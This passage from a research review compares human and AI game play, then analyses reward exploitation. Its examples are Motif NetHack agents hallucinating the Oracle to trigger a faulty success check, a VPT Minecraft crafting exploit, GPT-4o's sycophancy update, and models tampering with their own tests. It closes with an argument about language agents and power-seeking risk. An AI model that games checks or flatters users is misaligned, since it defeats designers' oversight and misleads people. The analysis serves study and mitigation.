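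| Player | Distance from human style | Share of possible attacks on soldiers carried out |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.78 |
| Rule-based opponent | 3.00 | 0.91 |
| RL opponent with two layers | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RL opponent with three layers | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Both RL opponents were much closer to human style than the rule-based one, and the two-layer opponent also attacked as often as people did when it had the chance. But participants did not rate the RL opponents as more human-like, and an opponent's distance from human style did not predict its rating.

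Ratings of human-likeness were higher when opponents seemed intelligent and fair. These two impressions together accounted for about a third of the variation. Attacking too readily may have made some opponents seem unfair, since every opponent with a fairness rating below 4 out of 7 attacked more often than the average person. But many others that attacked just as often were rated as fairer, so attack frequency explains only a little of the difference in fairness ratings.

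The study is too small to rule out a connection between an opponent's playing style and how human it seems. Only 27 people completed all three games, and each faced only one type of opponent. Nobody played against a real person, so there is no baseline for how human a real person would have seemed. People also beat the RL opponents about 80% of the time, and poor play may have been easier to notice than a human-like balance between attack and defence. The three numbers also leave out details that players see, such as the order of moves.

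Still, the result is a reason not to treat one kind of human-likeness as evidence of another. Even if Motif's agents match people's survival times and kill counts, observers might find their individual moves strange.

### Comparing guided agents with people directly

A direct test of Motif's claim would compare recorded human games with those of agents trained with and without a language model's judgements. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, come closer to this than the Motif study because they gave people and a language-guided agent the same games and advice.

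The 120 participants each played five of ten simple video games made of coloured squares. The players had to discover the rules and had 15 lives to complete four levels. One group learned only by playing, while the others also read advice from an earlier human or computer player. The researchers ran the agent 20 times under each condition to match the number of human attempts.

The agent keeps 20 possible sets of rules in the form of small programs, and updates them as it plays. If T is a set of rules, E is the agent's experience and L is the advice, then

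P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

The agent estimates P(E | T) by simulating the game under those rules. Llama 3.1 70B supplies P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed the rules would write that advice. Suppose two sets of rules fit the agent's experience equally well and were equally likely beforehand, but only one makes yellow squares deadly. If the language model assigns the advice "avoid yellow" eight times as much probability under that set as under the other, the agent will assign that set eight times as much probability as the other.

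Advice reduced risky encounters and led to earlier discoveries for both people and the agent. The main measure combined how many levels players completed with how quickly they did so, so the results are evidence about how learning progressed. They do not show that the agent and people took the same paths.

Unlike Motif's agents, which learn a policy from millions of attempts, this agent plans its moves using explicit rules. Its advice also comes from someone who has just played the same game, rather than from a language model's general knowledge. The similar effects of advice on people and this agent are therefore weak evidence about whether Motif's reward makes an RL agent more human-like.

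Researchers could test that with existing NetHack recordings. They could measure survival time, kills, experience and depth in human games, then calculate how far each agent's style is from the human players' styles, as van Ham did. The human games should use the same type of character as the agents. Beginners and experts should form separate groups, because an agent trained to survive might resemble one group much more than the other.

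## People and agents compared in the same games

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, recorded how adults, children and RL agents explored Crafter. Unlike the Motif study, their study includes data on people playing the same game as the agents. No language model guided any of the agents, so the study can't show whether such guidance makes agents explore more like people.

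### Exploring Crafter without a goal

The analysis covers 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. They watched a short video about the controller buttons and then played for up to 20 minutes. Lidayan and colleagues gave them no objective and showed no score. They also made the game easier to learn by lengthening the day and removing five advanced actions. 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft, which is similar.

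The researchers trained 13 agents of each of three kinds for a million steps, and also included agents that acted at random. The first kind, NovelD, earned a bonus for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. The second, APT, earned more reward when the states it visited were more spread out. The third received Crafter's usual reward for unlocking achievements. All the agents received labels for the objects around them instead of images, so they didn't have to learn to recognise objects such as trees.

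Adults did better than NovelD and APT on all five measures of exploration, which covered the achievements players unlocked and how much of the map they visited. The agents with the task reward did about as well as adults on one measure, the average number of achievements per game, which is the one closest to what they were rewarded for.

Agents needed more than 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. People took about 100 seconds to play 500 steps, so a full 20-minute session is roughly 6,000 steps.

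### Variety, information and control

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities that RL researchers use as the basis for intrinsic rewards, to see which rose with people's progress. They defined a state by the object in front of the player, the player's inventory and any recent improvement in food, water or energy.

State entropy measures the variety of states a player visits. If p(s) is the share of visits that went to state s, then

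H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

A player who divides their time equally among four states has an entropy of log 4 = 1.39, while one who spends 97% of it in one state and 1% in each of the others has an entropy of 0.17.

Information gain measures how much a player learns from trying things. The total information from taking action a in state s is log(1 + N), where N is the number of times the player has tried it. The first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth about 0.10. For one game,

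information gain = Σ [log(1 + N after the game) − log(1 + N before it)] / number of actions in the game

where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. The researchers averaged this over all of a player's games.

Empowerment measures control. It is the most that a player's choice of action can reveal about the next state:

E(s) = the maximum of I(S′; A | s) over all ways of choosing actions

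Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′. If four actions reliably lead to four different states, empowerment is log 4 = 1.39. If they all lead to the same state, it is 0. Lidayan and colleagues estimated empowerment from each player's own experience, treated untried actions as unpredictable, and added up the values for all states.

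People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not linked to achievements, perhaps because a player can collect a lot of it by trying every button everywhere, even though most attempts do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. The researchers therefore suggest that intrinsic rewards should favour variety early in exploration and control later.

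Part of the correlation comes from how entropy and empowerment are defined. Making a new tool changes a player's inventory and so leads to new states, which tends to raise entropy. Empowerment is a sum over states, so it also tends to grow as a player sees more of them. People who kept playing also had more time to raise both. The correlations are a reason to try these rewards on agents, but they don't show that people were seeking variety or control.

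### Children who named their goals

Some players talked to themselves, and children did so about twice as much as adults. Lidayan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 classify each remark as a goal ("I need meat!"), a question, both or neither. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'.

Children who voiced goals more often also unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. Questions showed no such link, and neither did the adults' goals. The children's result fits ELLM's idea that goals stated in words help exploration, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of ten children. The influence could also run the other way, or prior knowledge could explain both. A child who knows from Minecraft that wood makes tools can both say "I need wood" and make the tools.

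Language-model agents can also find things to do without an assigned task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents stacked blocks into towers, laid out patterns and set up bowling pins. Their prompt described them as curious and easily bored, which encouraged some of this behavior. They later did better than inexperienced agents on tasks such as building the tallest possible tower. The experiment had no human players for comparison.

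### Games whose rules defy common sense

People and language models both bring prior knowledge to Crafter, such as that trees give wood and water ends thirst. *Learn2Play Bench* makes such knowledge less useful by using 20 text games with hidden rules that are unfamiliar or counterintuitive. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. Dubey and colleagues instead hid or reversed the meanings of pictures.

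Players had five attempts to improve in most games and ten in the harder ones. The benchmark scales scores so that 100 is the best possible result in a game, or an estimate of it. The table includes Claude Code and OpenCode, programs that let a language model run code and keep files.

| Player | Average peak score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
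| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The first row shows the best of 21 to 30 students, chosen separately for each game, so it doesn't describe any one person. Each agent's peak is an average over three trials. The strongest agents were far ahead of a typical student, and their average score was higher than even that of the best students. But the agents had an advantage, because the students were not allowed to use code.

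#### Repeating and recovering

The benchmark also measures how much players repeat themselves. If a and b are the lists of actions from two consecutive attempts, and M is the number of actions in the stretches that match, then

similarity = 2M / (length of a + length of b)

Two lists of ten actions with six in common have a similarity of 0.6. The average similarity was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%).

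These figures suggest that good human players vary their strategy more than the agents do, but the two groups are hard to compare. The people are the three with the highest peak scores in each game, which favours players who set new records. The agents are six versions of Opus 5 that handle memory in different ways, and none is among the strongest agents in the table. One version keeps no memory between attempts, so it cannot detect when it is repeating itself. The difference in recovery could also be due to chance, since there were only 39 human setbacks.

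In the records of a game about combining gems, one Opus 5 agent failed at a few combinations, noted that high-value gems should never be combined, and kept repeating a plan that earned little more than half the possible score. The best people did better in this game, but agents did better in one about predicting a machine's outputs, where the agents wrote programs to test their theories. The two highest-scoring people in that game had almost stopped running tests by the fourth attempt.

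Models also differed in how much their improvement slowed when the characters or layout changed but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and 2.2 when these details changed. Opus 5 gained 4.1 and 3.5, respectively. In a game about feeding a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu after the menu changed.

### Changes in play with practice

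Higher scores don't show what a player has learned, so Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, examined individual moves in three games where the obvious move is often a poor one. The games were Othello on a small board, Four in a Row, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

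For each position, a program rates every legal move and turns the ratings into shares P(a) that add up to 1, with better moves getting larger shares. If a is the player's move and g is the obvious one, then

greedy value difference = average of P(a) − P(g) over all the player's moves

A player who always makes the obvious move scores 0. A second measure is how often the player finds a better move in positions where the obvious one is clearly bad.

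The human results come from 32 people, who each played one of the games at least 11 times. The median player improved on these measures within the first ten games. In Four in a Row, all 12 players came to choose the best column more often. In Othello, 10 of 11 players improved in critical positions, and all nine CircleCat players got better at cutting off the cat's escape routes.

Guo and colleagues ran four kinds of language-model agent that store lessons between games. These agents improved for short stretches and then got worse again. Their notes often contained sound advice, such as checking for threats or keeping future moves open, but the agents didn't reliably apply it. In Four in a Row, they sometimes misjudged where a piece would land. GPT-4o had a similar problem applying its knowledge in NetHack, where it could explain the danger of rotten food and still die from eating it.

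This contrast is starker than in *Learn2Play Bench*, where the best agents improved as much from early to late attempts as the best people did. The two comparisons used different agents and different games. Four in a Row and Othello require exact calculation at every move, while many of the Learn2Play games reward finding a hidden rule once and then using it.

### Steps to a first win

Only a few studies include people, language models and RL agents in the same games. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 32 adults learning simple grid games made of coloured squares, of the kind Colas and colleagues used. Eight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, played the games from text descriptions that gave colours and positions but no names such as "key" or "goal".

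The main measure is how many steps a player takes to win a level for the first time. The researchers compared an agent with people by calculating how far, on a logarithmic scale, the agent's whole distribution of step counts would have to shift to match the human distribution. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

| Player | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 |
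| An agent that infers rules, with a built-in list of possible ones | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 |
| Standard RL agent | 3.07 |
| RL agent that learns a model of the game | 3.22 |

Reasoning models took about as long as people to work out a new level, while RL agents without a language model needed far more experience. However, this measure includes only levels that a player wins. People solved 75% of their levels, while the best reasoning model solved 65% and the worst 11%.

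The models resembled people less after the first win. People needed a median of 32 steps for each later win on the same level, compared with 45 to 88 for the reasoning models. The smaller Qwen models often replayed their first winning route exactly, including its detours, even when they had mentioned a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models almost never did, so this may be a weakness of smaller models rather than of language models in general.

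The 32 people had played inside a brain scanner. The reasoning models' internal representations of the game predicted brain activity about ten times as well as those of the RL agents, but the correlations were no higher than about 0.1. For this test, the models only read descriptions of the people's games and didn't play, so the result is evidence about how they represent a scene, not about how they learn or plan.

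### From models that play to agents they guide

The language models in these studies choose their own actions. In ELLM and Motif, a language model influences the reward and a separate policy learns to act, so only some of the studies' findings apply to those two systems.

A language model's assumptions about what matters carry over to the agent most directly. If the model assumes that hard work leads to promotion, a reward learned from its judgements will favour hard work, even in a game where that assumption is false. A language model that plays the game itself can drop the assumption after a few failures. Motif's reward stays fixed while the agent trains, so only the task reward can teach the agent that the assumption is wrong. DECKARD would handle such a game better because it corrects the model's guesses whenever experience contradicts them.

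Guidance from a language model doesn't make an RL agent learn as fast as a reasoning model. Reasoning models need few steps because they can state a theory about the rules and revise it between moves. A guided RL agent still adjusts its policy gradually, over millions or even billions of steps.

The similarity figure of 0.66 also doesn't predict how repetitive a guided agent will be. A language model may repeat a plan because it is following its notes, whereas an RL agent repeats whatever earned a reward. Motif's agents kept returning to the same armour and weapons until the researchers reduced the reward for repeated messages. That change would not help a language model stuck on its own notes.

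In MaestroMotif, a language model writes the program that selects an agent's skills, so the model's planning errors can end up in that program. In one Learn2Play game, the player assigns hotel guests to haunted rooms, and each guest is safe only in some of them. An Opus 5 agent had worked out the rules but placed guests as they arrived, which left no safe room for the last one. It planned ahead on its next attempt. A skill-selecting program with the same flaw would repeat the mistake in every game until someone rewrote it.

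### Patterns in rock-paper-scissors

Players can get similar results while playing in different ways. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, all with patterns that an attentive player could exploit.

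People and models both won less often against more complicated opponents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner, but people's win rates came close to theirs given enough rounds. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

To explain the scores, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and repeatedly improves programs, in this case to predict a player's next move. They then compared the simplest programs that predicted each player well. All of these programs learn which moves have worked well and track the opponent's play. The program for people counts how often the opponent has chosen each move, while the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts how often each move follows another.

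Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle. All three moves are equally common, so a player can't predict the next one from how often each appears. But a player who tracks which move follows which will notice that paper always comes after rock, and can play scissors on the turn after each rock.

The program for people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were likewise worse at predicting people's moves. A program that predicts behaviour need not work the way the player does, and the program for people describes an average over people, some of whom may well track longer patterns. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using a language model as a stand-in for human players. An RL agent that practised with GPT-5.1 as its partner or opponent would be adapting to a player that notices patterns sooner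 than most people do.

### Learning from written advice

Colas and colleagues compared people with their agent, which infers a game's rules, on ten simple video games. Advice from earlier human players cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. The messages that helped people most also tended to help the agent, though the correlations were weak (about 0.2).

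Warnings were especially useful. In four of the games, people and agents who received warnings died 37% to 67% less often. In one of these four, advice about how objects combine also sped up key discoveries. People gained little from advice in games that depended mainly on quick reactions.

Incorrect advice also influenced behavior. About 11% of messages contained errors, and one warned that harmless green blocks were dangerous. The person and the agent who read it never touched green blocks in their first three attempts, while others touched them about five times.

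People wrote advice such as "orange is like terminator", which other people could interpret but the agent mostly couldn't. The agent learned more from advice written by other agents, which stated the rules in full, than from human advice. People gained at least as much from the agents' advice as from human advice.

Two simpler players show what the agent's design added. An RL agent that learned only by trial and error completed no levels within ten lives. Llama 3.1 70B, choosing actions directly, completed no levels in seven of the ten games and at most one in each of the others. Advice didn't significantly help it. The Llama result is out of date, since the reasoning models in Botos and colleagues' study solved many levels of similar games without advice.

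An ordinary RL policy can't interpret a new note, so something has to turn the advice into a goal, a reward or a rule. Some of the methods described earlier would lose the most valuable part, the warning. ELLM rewards only achieving goals, so it can't express "avoid yellow". Motif discards low rewards, so it would lose the warning too. Reward code can express a warning as a penalty, like the one for dropping the cup, but it would also penalize green blocks if the note falsely warned against them.

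### The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores

Comparisons with language models go out of date quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzle games and the leading AI systems scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The table combines later scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
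|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

These scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests.

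ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. A game counts as "solvable by humans" if at least two people finished it. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The completion rate ranged from 100% on one game to 2 of 14 people on another. A model scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median person, not counting people who got stuck on that level.

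Models were failing at the games in May. By September the best one, GPT-6 Astra, scored highly but played differently from people. With the more helpful software, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It also kept notes in a compressed algebraic notation of its own, while the people had no scratch pad.

To find out whether people and models explore similarly, researchers would have to compare what they try first, which mistakes they make and when they change approach. The human data for this comparison is already available, because ARC Prize has published step-by-step recordings of all 342 human attempts.

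## Reward exploitation when two rewards are combined

Reward exploitation means earning a reward in a way its designer did not intend. A success rate does not reveal it, because it shows only how often an agent passed a check, not how. One of the clearest cases comes from the 2023 Motif study, in which Klissarov and colleagues trained NetHack agents on the sum of a task reward and a reward learned from a language model's judgements.

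### How the agent found the Oracle

The Oracle task gives the agent 50 points for finding the Oracle, who lives on one of levels 5 to 9. Pierluca D'Oro explains in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that a program checks the squares next to the agent and records a success if one of them shows the Oracle's symbol.

Agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded. Those trained on the judgements alone played sensibly but, according to D'Oro, never found the Oracle either. Agents trained on the sum of the two rewards succeeded in about 30% of games. Neither novelty bonuses nor a reward that gave every game message the same value led to meaningful progress.

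When the researchers watched the successful agents, they saw that these almost never went past the first level. A typical success went like this:

1. The agent stayed near the start and survived for thousands of steps, until a monster called a yellow mold appeared.
2. It killed the mold.
3. It ate the corpse at once, which causes hallucination. A hallucinating player sees monsters as random creatures from other parts of the game.
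4. It stood beside another monster without attacking it.
5. The monster's appearance kept changing until it looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success.

The fourth step looks too dangerous to work so often. In a comment on *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, a reader pointed out that NetHack has about 385 types of monster. If all are equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in n changes is

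1 − (384/385)ⁿ

The chance of the Oracle appearing reaches 30% only after about 137 changes, and a beginner's character would rarely survive that many turns next to a monster. One of the lead authors later found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated creatures without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent could therefore keep pressing Enter until the Oracle appeared. By the same formula, a thousand presses would succeed about 93% of the time.

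D'Oro calls this wireheading, meaning that an agent interferes with its own senses or reward signal instead of achieving the goal in the world.

### Two acceptable rewards with a bad sum

Klissarov and colleagues coined the term "misalignment by composition" for unintended behaviour that appears when an agent learns from two rewards together, though each reward alone leads to acceptable behaviour. In their explanation, the agent learned from the judgements how to survive and deal with monsters, which it could not learn from the task reward. It then used those abilities to pursue the faulty goal set by the task reward.

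The agent found the trick through RL. The language model did not suggest it, and had only compared game messages before the agent's training began. But some of the language model's preferences may have helped. The reward model's highest-rated messages include "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?", which appears when a player is about to eat. A reward for reaching that question would lead the agent to many corpses, eventually including a yellow mold's. This link is plausible, but the study does not test it.

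An agent that maximises the sum of two rewards can choose a behaviour it would not choose under either reward alone. In an invented example, an agent can descend to the real Oracle, hallucinate the Oracle, or stay alive near the start. Descending succeeds 40% of the time and hallucinating succeeds 30% of the time, so with 50 points for a success, their average task rewards are 20 and 15. The learned reward is highest for staying alive near the start.

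| Behaviour | Task reward | Learned reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive near the start | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Descend to the real Oracle | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Hallucinate the Oracle near the start | 15 | 10 | **25** |

An agent with only the task reward would descend, and an agent with only the learned reward would stay near the start and survive. Hallucinating ranks second on each reward but gives the highest total, so a designer who tested each reward separately would not see the problem.

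The best strategy also depends on the weight w given to the learned reward. The total reward is 12w for surviving, 20 + 4w for descending and 15 + 10w for hallucinating. Hallucinating earns the most when w is between about 0.83 and 7.5. At lower weights the agent descends to the real Oracle, and at higher weights it ignores the task and survives.

The task reward alone leads to the real Oracle in this example, but it didn't in the NetHack experiment. D'Oro describes the agent trained on only that reward as aligned only in the sense that it was incompetent. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a capable agent with only the task reward would have behaved well.

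The example's mechanism is also less likely with the weights that Klissarov and colleagues actually used, which were 10 for the task reward and 0.1 for the judgements. One success added 500 to the combined reward, while a message with a learned reward of 1.2 added 0.12. The judgements could therefore hardly make up for a large difference in success rates, although discounting shrinks the value of a success that is thousands of steps away. It is more likely that they changed what the agent discovered than which behaviour gave the highest combined reward.

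### A faulty check and a stronger explorer

That suggests a simpler explanation, in which the success check was faulty from the start and earlier agents explored too poorly to find the fault. If so, any sufficiently capable agent might have found the same trick, whether or not the rewards were combined.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues include this case among the 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026). They report the original researchers' speculation that the learned reward made the search more powerful and so exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. They treat the case as a familiar kind of reward exploitation by a more competent agent. They give the success rate as 40%, while the original paper gives about 30%.

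The results with ONI, which learns its reward during play, also fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues raised success on the Oracle task with several rewards derived from language, even a crude one based on word matching. They mention the known exploit and kept the task because it was still hard, but they don't report how their own agents succeeded. If those agents were also hallucinating, the exploit doesn't depend on Motif's particular judgements.

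This makes other Oracle results hard to interpret. The largest Llama 2 model's advantage on this task may come partly from agents trained with it being better at exploiting the check, so it is weaker evidence than usual that a more knowledgeable judge makes a better guide.

#### Repairing the task

Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents on a repaired version of the task, in which a success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained with both rewards still solved it, though less often than they solved the original. Agents trained with the judgements alone did slightly better than the baselines.

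The repair shows that the exploit earned reward only because the check was faulty. With the check fixed, the same combination of rewards could lead agents to the real Oracle, so inability to do the real task does not explain the hallucination. The lower success rate suggests that reaching the real Oracle is harder, which would help explain why agents settled on the exploit.

Difficulty has a similar effect on current language models that play games directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with deliberate loopholes. For most models and games, the exploitation rate rose steadily with task difficulty. Instructions to obey the rules reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. The models were not learning from a combined reward, so the finding supports only the general point that a hard task makes a shortcut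 more attractive.

In their later MaestroMotif work, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the Oracle task with reaching the Delphi, the Oracle's level. They explained that a player has to pass through the Delphi to win the game but doesn't have to meet the Oracle. The change also avoids the earlier flaw, because hallucination alters how monsters look but not which level the agent is on.

#### An experiment to separate the explanations

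The two explanations differ on what a capable agent with only the task reward should do. It should also learn to hallucinate if the check is the whole problem, but it should go to the real Oracle if combining the rewards matters in the way the invented example describes.

To test this, researchers could start with an agent that has already learned to survive. They could begin some of its practice games near the real Oracle and others beside a yellow mold, so that it discovers both routes. They would then train copies of this agent further on the task reward alone, the judgements alone, or the sum of the two, and count how many successes happened during hallucination. Repeating the test with the repaired check would show how well each copy can do the real task.

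Another test would be to turn the learned reward into a potential, as Müller and Kudenko did, so that it could speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In the invented example, descending would again be the best policy. If NetHack agents still learned to hallucinate, that would suggest the check is at fault, although an agent can also settle on a poor policy because it found that one first.

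### A reworded prompt and a different policy

Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning. Agents trained with the new judgements went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, even though the faulty check was still in place. This is the strongest evidence that the check was not the only cause of the exploitation.

The original prompt had the language model analyze two "descriptions" and choose the one most likely to make progress towards the goal. The new prompt called them "messages" and had the model explain their meaning and obvious effect, comment on uncertainty, and choose the one most likely to show improvement. Both prompts could include the same hint about good play. The pairs of messages stayed the same, so only the language model's answers differed.

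Such a change can affect the reward even if the language model never reverses a choice. Suppose that under the first prompt it prefers a message about a corpse in 80% of comparisons with another message, and prefers the other message in 20%. Motif's reward model then learns a difference of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 between their rewards. Now suppose the request to comment on uncertainty turns half of these answers into "none", leaving 40% for the corpse, 10% for the other message and 50% for neither. Motif counts each "none" as half a vote for each message, which gives 65% to 35%. The difference falls to log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, less than half its earlier value.

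The next steps can enlarge this change. Motif gives no reward for messages below the median, so a small drop can eliminate a reward. An agent that receives less reward around corpses will probably eat fewer of them, which gives it fewer chances to hallucinate beside a monster. The first route that leads to a success brings a reward of 500, which makes the actions before it more likely. The agent then succeeds that way more often and becomes less likely to try the other route. A small early advantage can therefore determine which policy the agent learns.

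The wording may have affected behaviour in this way, but the researchers didn't trace the steps. They tested only one rewording and don't identify which judgements made the difference. The result also doesn't rule out the stronger-explorer explanation, since the two agents may have had similar abilities and happened to find different routes first. It does show that a faulty check combined with a language-model reward doesn't always produce the exploit.

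On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to the many ways of raising a score. An agent that collects a little less gold and kills a few more monsters still does about as well. The Oracle task counts only one event, which agents could trigger in two very different ways. D'Oro concludes that designers may find it hard to predict whether a system like this will behave as intended.

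### Similar cases

An older Minecraft case shows the same sensitivity to an agent's starting point, although its human knowledge came from videos rather than a learned reward. Dharna and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers in 2022 trained VPT to imitate human players, then used RL to teach it to make items. A player could make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it by clicking on it in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The reward function counted the item even though it was useless.

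The agent learned this trick and never made a wooden pickaxe, because it had no real crafting table. A version with extra training on the first few minutes of human games did not learn the trick. The researchers think this was because it already had a stronger habit of crafting things properly. As with the reworded prompt, the faulty reward stayed the same, and whether it caused a problem depended on the agent's prior.

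An agent that fakes a crafting table loses reward later in the game, and if it knows how to use real tools, it loses more than it gains by faking them. On the Oracle task, success ends the game, so no later loss can discourage the agent from exploiting the hallucinated Oracle.

In 2023, D'Oro warned that chat models might develop similar problems, because their developers often train them on several rewards at once. Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

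OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. As in the invented example, adding a reward shifted the balance between behaviours. The case fits the definition of misalignment by composition less well, because user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and a model trained on them alone might also have learned to flatter users. OpenAI also changed several things at once and did not publish a test of the new reward by itself.

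Adding a learned reward can also reduce exploitation. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trained language models on programming puzzles in which they could tamper with their own evaluation. A hidden set of correct tests measured their actual accuracy. Alongside the automatic reward, the models received a learned reward for answers that a second network could not distinguish from demonstrations. Accuracy rose almost as high as with a reward based on the hidden tests, with very little tampering, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering.

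The proposed explanation is that once tampering becomes common, the second network classifies it as typical of the model, and the reward for it falls. With the learned reward alone, accuracy hardly improved. The paper adds that the method will not always prevent exploitation and depends on demonstrations that contain the desired behaviour. In the Oracle task, Motif's reward rated messages one at a time and had no mechanism for making hallucinating less rewarding as the agent did it more often from game to game.

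Other researchers add a learned preference reward or have a language model check whether an answer fulfils the purpose of an instruction. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), these remedies require running an additional model throughout training, which takes more memory and computing time. Once someone had watched the agent play the Oracle task, the problem could be fixed with much less computation, because the program only had to check whether the agent was hallucinating.

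## What an agent inherits from human-like knowledge

Researchers could fix the Oracle task after they saw an agent exploit it, but no designer can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. For example, a person tidying someone else's kitchen knows not to throw away the photographs on the fridge, but a designer is unlikely to think of including that in a reward function.

An agent guided by human text might inherit norms like this one without anybody specifying them. Its behaviour might also be easier to predict, because it would pursue familiar goals in familiar ways, and some of its goals would be sentences that a person could read and correct. But human text also describes plenty of theft and violence, and a norm found in a language model's answers may be lost when those answers are converted into a reward or a policy.

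### The argument for goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) give the fullest statement of the hope in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They argue that language agents make it less likely that people will lose control of advanced AI. These agents are programs that repeatedly call a language model, keep their goals, beliefs and plans as written sentences, and act on them. In one simulated town, for example, a character with the goal of running in a local election spent the day asking the other residents for their votes.

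In ordinary training, the reward sometimes fails to capture the goal. Researchers in one experiment wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a designer could tell a language agent in English to put the red brick on the blue one, and that a model like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a brick from stacking it.

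Training can also teach the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Another team trained an agent to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. A language agent whose stated goal is to open chests should collect only as many keys as it needs. A third agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, which a language agent could be told in one sentence.

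Finally, a language agent's behavior is easier to explain, because people can read its plan and ask for the reasons behind it. They can't do this with a trained policy, whose choices can look strange even to experts. During AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, live commentators took one of its decisive moves for a mistake.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then quantify this. They start from an estimate that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened and on someone having built artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as an agent that can make and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.

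| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that rarely seek power are much harder to build than similar systems that do | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
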